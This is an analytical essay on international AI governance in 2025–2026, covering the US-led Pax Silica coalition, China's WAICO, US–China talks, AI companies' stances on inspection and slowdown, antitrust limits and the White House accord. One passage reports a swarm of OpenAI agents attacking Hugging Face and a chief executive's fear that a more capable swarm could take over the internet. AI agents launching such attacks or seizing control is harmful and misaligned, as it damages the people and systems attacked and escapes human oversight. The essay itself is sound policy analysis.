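The American objection to outside control of AI is much broader than a fear of China. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He again rejected global governance in New Delhi in February 2026, arguing that bureaucracy and central control would keep people from enjoying AI's benefits. His government still signed the voluntary New Delhi declaration, so he was objecting to authority rather than to all cooperation.

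At a summit in Washington on 25 June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state responsible for economic growth, criticised governments that try to build and control every layer of the supply chain at home (Prokerala, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, meaning a country's ability to contribute to future breakthroughs. Each trusted partner would specialise in what it does well and rely on the others for the rest.

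This makes economic sense. Hardly any country could afford to make its own chips, and even the United States depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands. But specialisation leaves some partners much easier to replace than others. On the day Helberg spoke, Anthropic's Fable 5 was still switched off because of the American order against foreign users. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of his coalition were seeking reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models.

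Helberg's target was also narrower than what other governments mean by digital sovereignty. Chinese officials use the phrase for a state's right to choose its own rules, and European officials mostly use it for control over their infrastructure and data. A country can pursue either goal without trying to manufacture its own chips.

At the same summit, Christopher Landau, the deputy secretary of state, dismissed the "myth" that global AI governance was developing in the UN and the "so-called" World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). He argued that companies, not governments, had built America's frontier technology. Because he rejected both bodies, the American position is hard to explain by China's role in WAICO alone. The United States had also voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel, which can only write reports. That vote was hardly necessary to protect sovereignty,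 since a report cannot overrule an American law. Officials may fear that the panel's findings will become norms and then rules, as voluntary food standards did in trade law.

The American position also depends on who is president. Under President Biden, American diplomats drafted the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. Like the New Delhi declaration, the resolution was not binding.

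A better argument for the American view than national advantage is that countries that regulate separately can compare results and copy what works. If a single authority chose a bad rule, the rule would apply everywhere, and nobody could see how an alternative would have worked. This argument is strong for medical chatbots, whose mistakes are mostly local and correctable, but weaker for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because one country's mistake would harm all the others.

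### What Pax Silica members undertake

Helberg and Landau were speaking at a meeting of Pax Silica, a coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals. Its seven founders were the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined early in 2026. The June summit brought in ten more partners: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. Tanner and colleagues counted 24 signatories after the summit, and ChinaTechNews counted 25 in August. Taiwan endorsed the coalition's principles in a separate statement.

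Members sign a declaration that encourages them to cooperate along the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and models, and to keep sensitive technology from countries they consider a threat. The declaration is not legally binding, and it gives members no vote and no guaranteed supply of chips.

A wider group signed a second text in June, the AI Opportunity Statement, which favours growth over restrictive regulation. It has 35 signatories, including the United States.

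The coalition has little money so far. In July the State Department invited applications for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each, using funds left over from an American law that subsidises chipmaking. The projects would build a system that certifies where chips, AI equipment and minerals come from and speeds them through customs. The first trial would be in Panama's ports. At the Brookings discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, several participants asked what Pax Silica had to offer, since it had published no framework or plan.

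### The letter to 35 governments

In August 2026, Reuters obtained a State Department draft addressed to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the draft at length. The draft said that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and described signing the Pax Silica declaration as a commitment that ruled out membership of "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. It named neither China nor WAICO, but an American official told Reuters that its purpose was to tell countries they couldn't have it both ways.

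The draft was undated, and officials could still change it. Washington had not sent it by 19 August, so it is evidence of what some officials wanted, not of settled policy. Its logic was also awkward, because the coalition had at most 25 signatories and at least ten of the 35 governments would have received a warning about a declaration they had never signed. For the governments that had signed, the declaration had no legal force and did not commit them to staying out of other organisations.

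China's foreign ministry replied on 19 August. According to ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026), spokesman Lin Jian said that every country had the right to choose partners to suit its own conditions and needs, and that China did not want to form camps. The Chinese embassy in Washington said such pressure would "stifle global AI advances", as quoted in China Daily's *Washington should stop creating division by coercing other nations to take sides* (2026).

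Both replies describe a principle that suits China, whose organisation has no rule against members joining another. But China does make countries choose when it cares enough about an issue. For example, it refuses diplomatic relations with any government that recognises Taiwan.

### Whether a coalition spreads control or moves it

American officials object to centralised control of AI and prefer partnerships among free-market countries. Whether a partnership led by one state avoids concentrating control depends on what new abilities its members gain.

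Pax Silica has done little to reduce the concentration of AI capability. Its leading members already hold most of the world's AI compute and make the most advanced chipmaking machines. The coalition makes their supply chains more secure, but a customs system in Panama doesn't give Panama computing capacity of its own. The coalition could do more if its funding grows, as the Brookings participants expected.

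Pax Silica is not a central authority either, because it claims no power over states outside it and members can leave at any time. But the letter would have given the State Department a new say over which international organisations its partners may join. WAICO's founding agreement gives China no such power over members. A Pax Silica member that disagreed would have had no council in which to propose an amendment and no vote on whether to expel it.

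The members' real influence depends on what they supply. The Netherlands could bargain over such a demand, because American chip companies cannot do without ASML's machines, but El Salvador could not. The coalition therefore moves control from formal votes to private talks in Washington, where a few indispensable suppliers have influence and the other members have very little.

WAICO has the opposite weakness, since its members have equal votes but depend on China's technology. In both groups, small states must ask the leading power for what they most want.

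### China's case for the UN

China set out its view of digital sovereignty in a position paper of 23 July 2026, which it took to UN talks on cybersecurity in New York. ChinaTechNews quotes the paper's claim that countries have a right to "independently choose their paths" in developing digital technology. China also calls the UN the main channel for AI governance and opposes rules that a few countries write for everyone.

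China's complaint about being excluded from AI rule-making deserves more credit than American officials give it. China is outside several of the existing forums, including the G7. In 2023, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands coordinated their limits on chipmaking equipment without China, which was their target. No government, including the United States, would promise to obey rules that its main rivals wrote without it. A country such as Ethiopia has even more reason to object, because it has no chips or models to bargain with. The UN is the obvious place to address this complaint, since nearly every state is already a member.

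The UN is also a safe choice for China. The General Assembly cannot bind its members, and China can veto binding decisions in the Security Council. China can therefore support a central role for the UN without much risk of foreign inspections at Chinese AI companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. It also doesn't need a strong institution to spread its open-weight models, because people in most countries can already download them.

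Digital sovereignty also protects Beijing's control at home. Chinese regulators require companies to register public chatbots and to keep forbidden political content out of their answers. An international standard that protected free expression would conflict with those rules, whoever wrote it. Beijing and Washington therefore hold much the same view of binding authority, although Beijing praises the UN and Washington attacks it.

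### Europe and India

The European Union exercises central authority over 27 countries, so it has little basis for objecting to such authority in principle. At the UN's Geneva dialogue, Roberto Viola, the European Commission's senior official for digital policy, called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

European governments are more cautious about authority they do not control. The EU has ratified the Council of Europe treaty, which adds little to what EU law already required. WAICO would require even less, but the EU would not have as much influence over its text.

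The European Union has joined Pax Silica, whose American organisers criticise the kind of regulation the Union is known for. It can do so because the Pax Silica declaration is not binding. European leaders also want secure supplies of chips and have begun to worry about the cost of their own rules. According to Tanner and colleagues, the Union has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months.

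India's position is harder to classify. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for a collective effort on AI governance and standards, and said governance should also ensure access for the Global South. At home, his government's November 2025 guidelines rely mostly on existing laws and voluntary measures. India then hosted the New Delhi summit, where it joined Pax Silica, and stayed out of WAICO.

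India has long resisted treaties that make some countries' advantages permanent. It never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it still calls discriminatory because only five members may keep nuclear weapons. The draft agreement to halt superintelligence would invite the same complaint, since only the United States and China would initially sit on its executive council. India has no lead in AI to protect, but it hopes to have frontier companies one day. It might accept an inspectorate that treated every country alike but refuse one that kept the present leaders ahead.

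Smaller governments are less able to act on principle. Several participants in the Brookings discussion warned that Pax Silica and WAICO together could turn AI governance into a contest between two camps. Companies are less concerned with taking sides, and some are choosing Chinese models where American ones are expensive or unavailable, while others are using both.

### Kazakhstan in both groups

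Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, the American coalition, in late June 2026, at the summit where Landau mocked WAICO, the Chinese organisation. Three weeks later it signed the WAICO agreement. It also belongs to the commission on AI that the UN's telecoms agency helped to launch in July. ChinaTechNews' *US Issues Ultimatum to Countries in AI Race* (2026) identifies Kazakhstan as the country in both the American and Chinese camps, and reports an American official's warning that a country cannot stay a trusted partner in one while taking part in the other.

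Kazakhstan has practical reasons to want both. It shares a border of more than 1,700 kilometres with China, one of its two largest trading partners. Its national supercomputer, Alem.cloud, runs on Nvidia's H200 chips, which the country could not have bought without American permission. It also has large mineral deposits, which are probably what Pax Silica's other members most want from it.

| Choice | What Kazakhstan could gain | What it would risk |
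|---|---|---|
| Both | Closer ties to the American chip supply, a vote in Shanghai, and rival offers to compare | Expulsion from Pax Silica if Washington enforces a choice |
| Pax Silica only | Better standing with American officials and chipmakers | Irritating a powerful neighbour, and no say in WAICO's standards |
| WAICO only | A vote, and easier access to Chinese projects | More dependence on China, and perhaps a harder time buying American chips |
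| Neither | No ultimatum from either side | No part in either group's decisions, though it could still buy American services and download Chinese models |

A small calculation shows when belonging to both makes sense. Let A be the value to Kazakhstan of Pax Silica, C the value of WAICO, and p the chance that Washington expels it for belonging to both. Membership of both is then worth

C + (1 − p)A

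while Pax Silica alone is worth A. Belonging to both is better if C is greater than pA, or in other words if p is less than C/A. If Pax Silica is worth ten times as much as WAICO, Kazakhstan should stay in both as long as the chance of expulsion is below 10%.

The figures are guesses. C may be small, because developing countries can apply for China's training places without joining WAICO. A may also be small, because Pax Silica promises nobody any chips. The formula also assumes that expulsion comes without warning. If Washington first sent a letter and allowed time to respond, Kazakhstan would have little reason to choose early, because it could join both, wait for the letter and then leave WAICO, losing only C.

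Kazakhstan can also delay ratifying the WAICO agreement, which it has signed but apparently had not ratified by early December. A signatory can withdraw simply by announcing that it will not ratify, whereas a member must give a year's notice and might be unable to satisfy an American demand in time. But a country that has only signed has no vote when the Council adopts its first rules.

WAICO needed only one more ratification at that point. If Kazakhstan ratified, a Pax Silica member would have brought the organisation into existence, which Washington would certainly notice. Beijing might offer something in return, perhaps the regional office for Central Asia that President Tokayev has asked to host. Kazakhstan would lose this bargaining power as soon as another country ratified.

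Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, but decisions by either group's leader can still affect it. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict China's access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, where Chinese customers can rent computing power. A Kazakh data centre with American chips would probably lose those customers, and neither membership gave Kazakhstan a say in the decision.

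### What Washington and Beijing agreed between themselves

A month after drafting their letter, American officials opened their own talks on AI with China. The two governments had tried this once before, in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* explains that the Geneva channel ended when the American president changed, mainly because of who had staffed it.

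Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Expectations were low. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, thought the first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, met in New York on 20 September, and the two sides proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Each side still suspected the other, and accusations of AI theft continued.

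The two governments made the plan official during Xi's state visit to Washington that week. They established a regular dialogue on AI, with another round due in November, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American statement about "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI, while the Chinese statement it quotes refers to AI. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) carried the Associated Press's assessment that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought the working-level contacts could stop problems from escalating.

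In November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. That could be useful even between rivals, because a better test for dangerous biology knowledge helps whoever runs it. But the channel was still mostly a promise. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The Geneva channel had failed because of its staffing.

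Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent announced afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. This went further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons, but how much further is unclear because Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military actions. The first wording would forbid ships from shooting down missiles automatically, which navies already allow because a human would be too slow. The second might not forbid anything that either army plans. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

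The limits of the new cooperation were evident that same week. The Commerce Department tightened its chip rules three days before the meeting. Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Bessent told reporters that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

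So rivals can cooperate on AI without a shared institution, at least on warnings and general principles. Their agreement avoids all four reasons for resistance. Neither government accepted an outside rule or gave up any of its lead, there is little for either to cheat on, and the only thing to run is a communication line. An agreement to limit training runs would raise all four objections.

A Tsinghua University scholar quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina made a similar distinction. She called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended narrower work, including joint exercises and an incident channel, partly because one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Most participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the UN could achieve much unless the two powers first cooperated on specific problems, such as responding to harm caused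 by an open-weight model. If they are right, such talks may help lead to a stronger institution as well as substitute for one.

The channel will be useful only if officials use it under pressure. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two armed forces had a telephone link. Sending an AI alert would be even harder, because the government would often have to admit that one of its own companies had lost control of something.

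The arrangement does not include other countries, and its published wording does not oblige the United States or China to pass warnings on to them. If a faulty American model began to damage banks in several countries, American officials might call their Chinese counterparts, but Kazakh officials would depend on one of their two partners choosing to warn them.

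## Why AI companies resist international control, and when they ask for it

If a faulty model began to damage banks, its developer would probably know before any government did. Companies hold the weights and training records and employ most of the people who understand them. An international body with authority over frontier AI would therefore need the companies' cooperation or the power to compel it. Some companies have asked for such a body.

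A company that resists international control may object to binding rules, disclosing its secrets, limits on releasing model weights, or a rival's dominance. Few companies object to all four. A ban on open weights would barely affect Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, but it would take away Moonshot's main attraction for foreign users. Mandatory testing might suit Anthropic, while Nvidia, which sells chips across the industry, might dislike it.

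### OpenAI's call for an inspectorate

In *Governance of superintelligence* (22 May 2023), OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority, which could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed their models. The founders also suggested that governments could run a joint project, or that everyone could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year.

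OpenAI's founders wanted this authority to deal only with threats to human survival and to let each country decide what an AI may say. Companies and open-source projects could build models below the threshold without licences or audits, and the founders thought the systems of 2023 did not need either. The strong controls OpenAI asked for would therefore have applied only to systems that did not yet exist, with light rules for those it was already selling.

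Two days later, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, although he withdrew the threat within the week. The two positions are logically compatible, because the Act would have covered existing products. But a company has an obvious reason to prefer future inspections to regulation of its current products.

Altman repeated the nuclear comparison in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. He said the world "urgently" needed to regulate AI and that an organisation like the IAEA could coordinate the work, according to The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman says world urgently needs AI regulation*. Coordination is a weaker role than the inspections he wanted in 2023, though news reports may have shortened what he said. In the same speech, he warned that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin". Daily Sabah's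 *AI regulation 'urgently' needed, OpenAI's Altman says* (2026) adds that he had warned in 2025 that too tight an approach could hold the United States back.

### Anthropic's case for slowing down together

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed binding national rules modelled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Independent testers would examine every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. Amodei wanted democracies to coordinate their rules while each kept full authority over its own affairs.

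By September he also wanted to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons: AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators the access an employee has, so that they can check its training as well as its finished models.
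2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

The third step would bring in China. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei ranked the possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be hardest. He compared this limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but let each side keep its deterrent.

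In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also wants to keep chip controls on China. Beijing would have to accept a limit on how fast it develops AI from a country that was also restricting its access to chips. A Chinese official could fairly describe that offer as a request to stay second, but Beijing might agree if it feared losing control of AI more than falling behind.

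### Companies that depend on open models

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an open letter arguing for open AI models in July 2024. He wrote that Apple's rules had restricted what Meta could build for phones, and that he did not want to depend on another company's AI in the same way. He also argued that keeping weights secret would not keep them from China, whose spies could steal them. Chatham House reports that he has since called for the United States to lower barriers to open models so that they can compete with Chinese ones.

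At a conference in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered Amodei with "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026), which quotes the Guardian. Nvidia sells more chips when many companies train and run models, so both a slowdown and a monopoly would hurt it. It has also resisted one technical basis for a treaty, arguing on its blog in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches or back doors because hackers would find them. Inspectors wouldn't need a kill switch, but they would want chips to report at least some of their use.

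In November 2023, while governments were finishing the EU's AI Act, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, argued that Europe should regulate products instead of the models underneath them. The French government fought for lighter rules on models, and the final text exempts many open models from some duties. In February 2024 Mistral released its best model without open weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard the company described as Europe's open alternative. In July 2025 Mensch joined other executives in asking for a two-year delay to parts of the Act. A week later Mistral agreed to sign the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign.

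Alibaba and Moonshot have said much less in public about an international authority, but their commercial interest is clearer. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that he wanted its Qwen models to become the Android of the AI era, a free system on which others build. Yet Alibaba has not released the weights of its largest Qwen models. For both companies, the most immediate threat to open release comes from Chinese officials, who have discussed restricting foreign access.

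| Company | Has asked for or accepted | Has resisted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An inspectorate for future superintelligence | Tight rules on current products |
| Anthropic | Mandatory testing and a speed limit | A full pause, and looser chip controls |
| Meta | Lower barriers to open models | The EU's voluntary code |
| Nvidia | Faster development | A slowdown, and kill switches in chips |
| Mistral | Rules on products, and the EU's voluntary code | Rules on the models themselves |
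| Alibaba | Wide use of its free models | Releasing the weights of its largest models |

Employees do not always share their company's view. In July 2026, more than 1,200 staff of leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026).

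### Promises, lobbying and money

At the international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, later 20, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company sets its own limit and decides whether its models have crossed it. Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu signed, but Alibaba and Moonshot did not. By late 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, listed only 12 companies with published policies.

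OpenAI's lobbying fits its preference for later regulation. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, which Time magazine published the following year, OpenAI argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. In March 2025 it answered a White House consultation by proposing voluntary cooperation with the federal government and relief from state AI laws. In the same consultation, Anthropic instead asked the government to test models for threats to national security and to tighten chip controls.

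OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000, and Meta's was about $24 million. These totals cover every subject from taxes to data centres, so they are a better measure of access to politicians than of opposition to safety rules.

Campaign donations are more revealing. In 2025, Brockman, who had signed OpenAI's 2023 call for inspectors, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that campaigns against state AI laws and spent money to defeat the sponsor of New York's. The money was their own, and the committee supports a single national framework. But it wants that framework to be light, whereas the 2023 proposal imagined individual countries taking up parts of the inspectorate's work early. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that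 supports AI safeguards.

Anthropic has also accepted some burdens itself. It promised in September to admit embedded evaluators and had begun working with them by November, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei likened the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors answer to a public authority that can penalise the bank, whereas a laboratory can presumably end its contract with an evaluator. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A delay is better evidence than a speech, although its significance is hard for outsiders to judge unless they know what the company would otherwise have trained.

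### Do the leaders want rules that keep others out?

Critics suspect that leading companies ask for regulation to protect themselves from competition, which economists call regulatory capture. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* says Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. As an argument, the charge runs like this:

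1. Much of the cost of complying with a rule is fixed, so it weighs more on a small company than on a large one.
2. The rule applies to the small company.
3. Small companies therefore grow more slowly or give up.
4. The leaders gain from this, and it is why they support the rule.

Anthropic supported New York's RAISE Act. *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the payments news site The Paypers, reports that from January 2027 the act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million.

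Suppose compliance takes 20 people who cost $400,000 each, or $8 million a year. That is 0.016% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue, 1.6% for one with $500 million, and 40% for one with $20 million. The first premise is therefore correct, but the second is false for this law, because the company with $20 million is exempt. A company just above the $500 million threshold pays a hundred times as large a share as the leader, but 1.6% is unlikely to ruin it. A different weakness of the law is that, on these figures, a single maximum fine would cost an eighth as much as a year's compliance.

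Stricter rules could favor large companies. The Illinois law that Anthropic also backed will require annual independent audits from 2028, and audits cost more than reports. Amodei admits that under a rigid safety framework, 95% of the work can go to requirements that hardly matter. A large company can absorb that waste more easily than a small one, and it has more people to argue about the wording of the rules.

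Thresholds matter even more in an international agreement. Several of the proposed treaties would regulate training runs from 10^24 operations. On the MIRI draft's optimistic assumptions, such a run takes 16 H100s about two years, or 280,000 chip-hours. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $560,000, which a university department or a modest start-up could raise. A run at 10^26 operations, the threshold California uses together with a revenue test, would cost about $56 million. The regulatory capture argument is weak against California's rule but much stronger against a treaty with the lower threshold, unless the treaty body pays small developers' compliance costs.

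Exempting small companies does not help a large open-weight developer. Amodei's June proposal would let the government reverse a release, but nobody can recall weights that Meta or Moonshot has published. A regulator might therefore refuse to let them publish at all. This might be right for a model that could help design a virus, but it would still do the most harm to the competitors that give their models away.

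A speed limit could also protect the leaders, depending on what it limits. Suppose one developer has a capability of 100 and another has 50. If both may improve by at most 20% a year, the leader can keep its two-to-one advantage by growing at the limit. If the limit applies only to the frontier, the follower can grow faster until it catches up. OpenAI wrote in 2023 about limiting growth "at the frontier", which is the version more favorable to challengers. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety without giving up "commercial advantage", so his critics will want to know which version he means.

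The evidence on the fourth premise, which concerns motive, is mixed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it called for a slowdown. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but does not want the industry to police itself. However, New York's law binds Anthropic and exempts most of its possible challengers, and a company that mainly wanted to suppress challengers would be unlikely to choose such a law. A regulator can support a rule that improves safety without settling the question of motive, set a high threshold, and leave the drafting to people who don't work for the leading companies.

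### Why companies cannot simply agree

The leading AI companies could slow down without a treaty, but any company that did so alone would lose customers and investors to those that kept going, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They need to agree to slow down together, and American competition law makes such agreements risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which may include agreements between rivals to delay a product or make it less capable.

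Good intentions are a weak defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this argument, holding that the law does not allow competitors to decide that competition itself is harmful. AI companies could argue that their case is different, particularly if they only shared test results or agreed on a common test. An agreement on the pace of development looks more like the engineers' ban. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

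On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all such subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies made most of the illegal agreement in public on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis replied approvingly (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*). They argue that slower progress would make their subscriptions worth less. They also cite the July staff statement as an early sign of coordination (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

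The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself or ask the government for regulation or an exemption. They object only to what they call collective restraint. To win, they will have to show that the four companies agreed on something, and a few friendly posts on social media may not be enough to prove that. American courts don't usually infer a conspiracy just because rivals behave alike. But even a lawsuit that fails can discourage cooperation, because the risk of paying triple damages will lead a company's lawyers to advise it to stop talking.

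Amodei foresaw the problem in his essay, which asked the government to mediate between the laboratories or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI could start without waiting for an exemption. Both may be right, because a company can admit evaluators on its own, but a shared limit on the pace of development requires an agreement.

An antitrust waiver from the Justice Department would only be a promise not to prosecute, so private subscribers could still sue. Congress could pass an exemption, or the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The government used that procedure in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment. None of these measures would protect a company from European or Chinese competition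 law. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported that most of the antitrust experts it asked about AI in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

An international agreement could solve this problem if governments wrote its limits into national law, because companies would not be conspiring with each other by obeying the law. But Trump rejected the companies' September calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy".

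### The White House accord

The companies got a voluntary agreement from a president who opposed new regulation. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Musk, Brockman, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang and Google's Sundar Pichai as attending the meeting. These executives disagreed on most other issues.

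The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes it as "morally binding", with room for federal legislation later. Vice President JD Vance welcomed it as an example of working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Basu (2026) was more critical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizing the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

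Deadlines were announced on 3 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that the six companies have until 31 December 2026 to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, a month before minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company that misses a deadline would be embarrassed and might anger the president, which can hurt a business that needs federal contracts and permits.

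The accord is faster than any treaty, and it includes Nvidia and Meta, which might have fought a law. But it doesn't cover Mistral or any Chinese developer, and it does nothing to slow the race among its six signatories. Foreign governments can't hold a company to it, since the companies made their promises to the White House.

The public may not learn much either. Trump's order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release, but its framework is confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the president on 9 September to publish it. Without knowing the terms of the review, a foreign government such as Indonesia's has little basis for relying on the result.

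### What only a home government can give

A company can offer an international body some things without anyone's permission. It can publish its safety framework, report incidents, give poorer members cheap subscriptions, invite the body's experts to test a model, or release model weights that its government has not restricted. WAICO or a UN agency could start collecting such offers now, although companies could withdraw most of them at will.

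The right to enter a laboratory, see training records or stop a training run has to come from law, most importantly the law of the country where the company trains its models. That country's government would also have to order the company to answer questions truthfully, protect it from antitrust suits if it and its rivals slowed down together, and punish it if it cheated. Governments could promise all this in a treaty, but American officials would have to carry it out at Anthropic and Chinese officials at Moonshot.

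Large markets give their regulators some power over foreign companies. The European Commission can enforce the AI Act against American developers because they want to sell in Europe. Members of an international body could likewise set common conditions for sales in their countries, and a company might accept them to keep its customers there. The company could also leave those markets, as OpenAI's Sam Altman briefly threatened to do in Europe in 2023, and keep training the same model at home.

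A company's home government can also block cooperation that the company wants. While the American order of June 2026 was in force, Anthropic could not have let a Brazilian or Japanese inspector examine Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even if it had wanted to.
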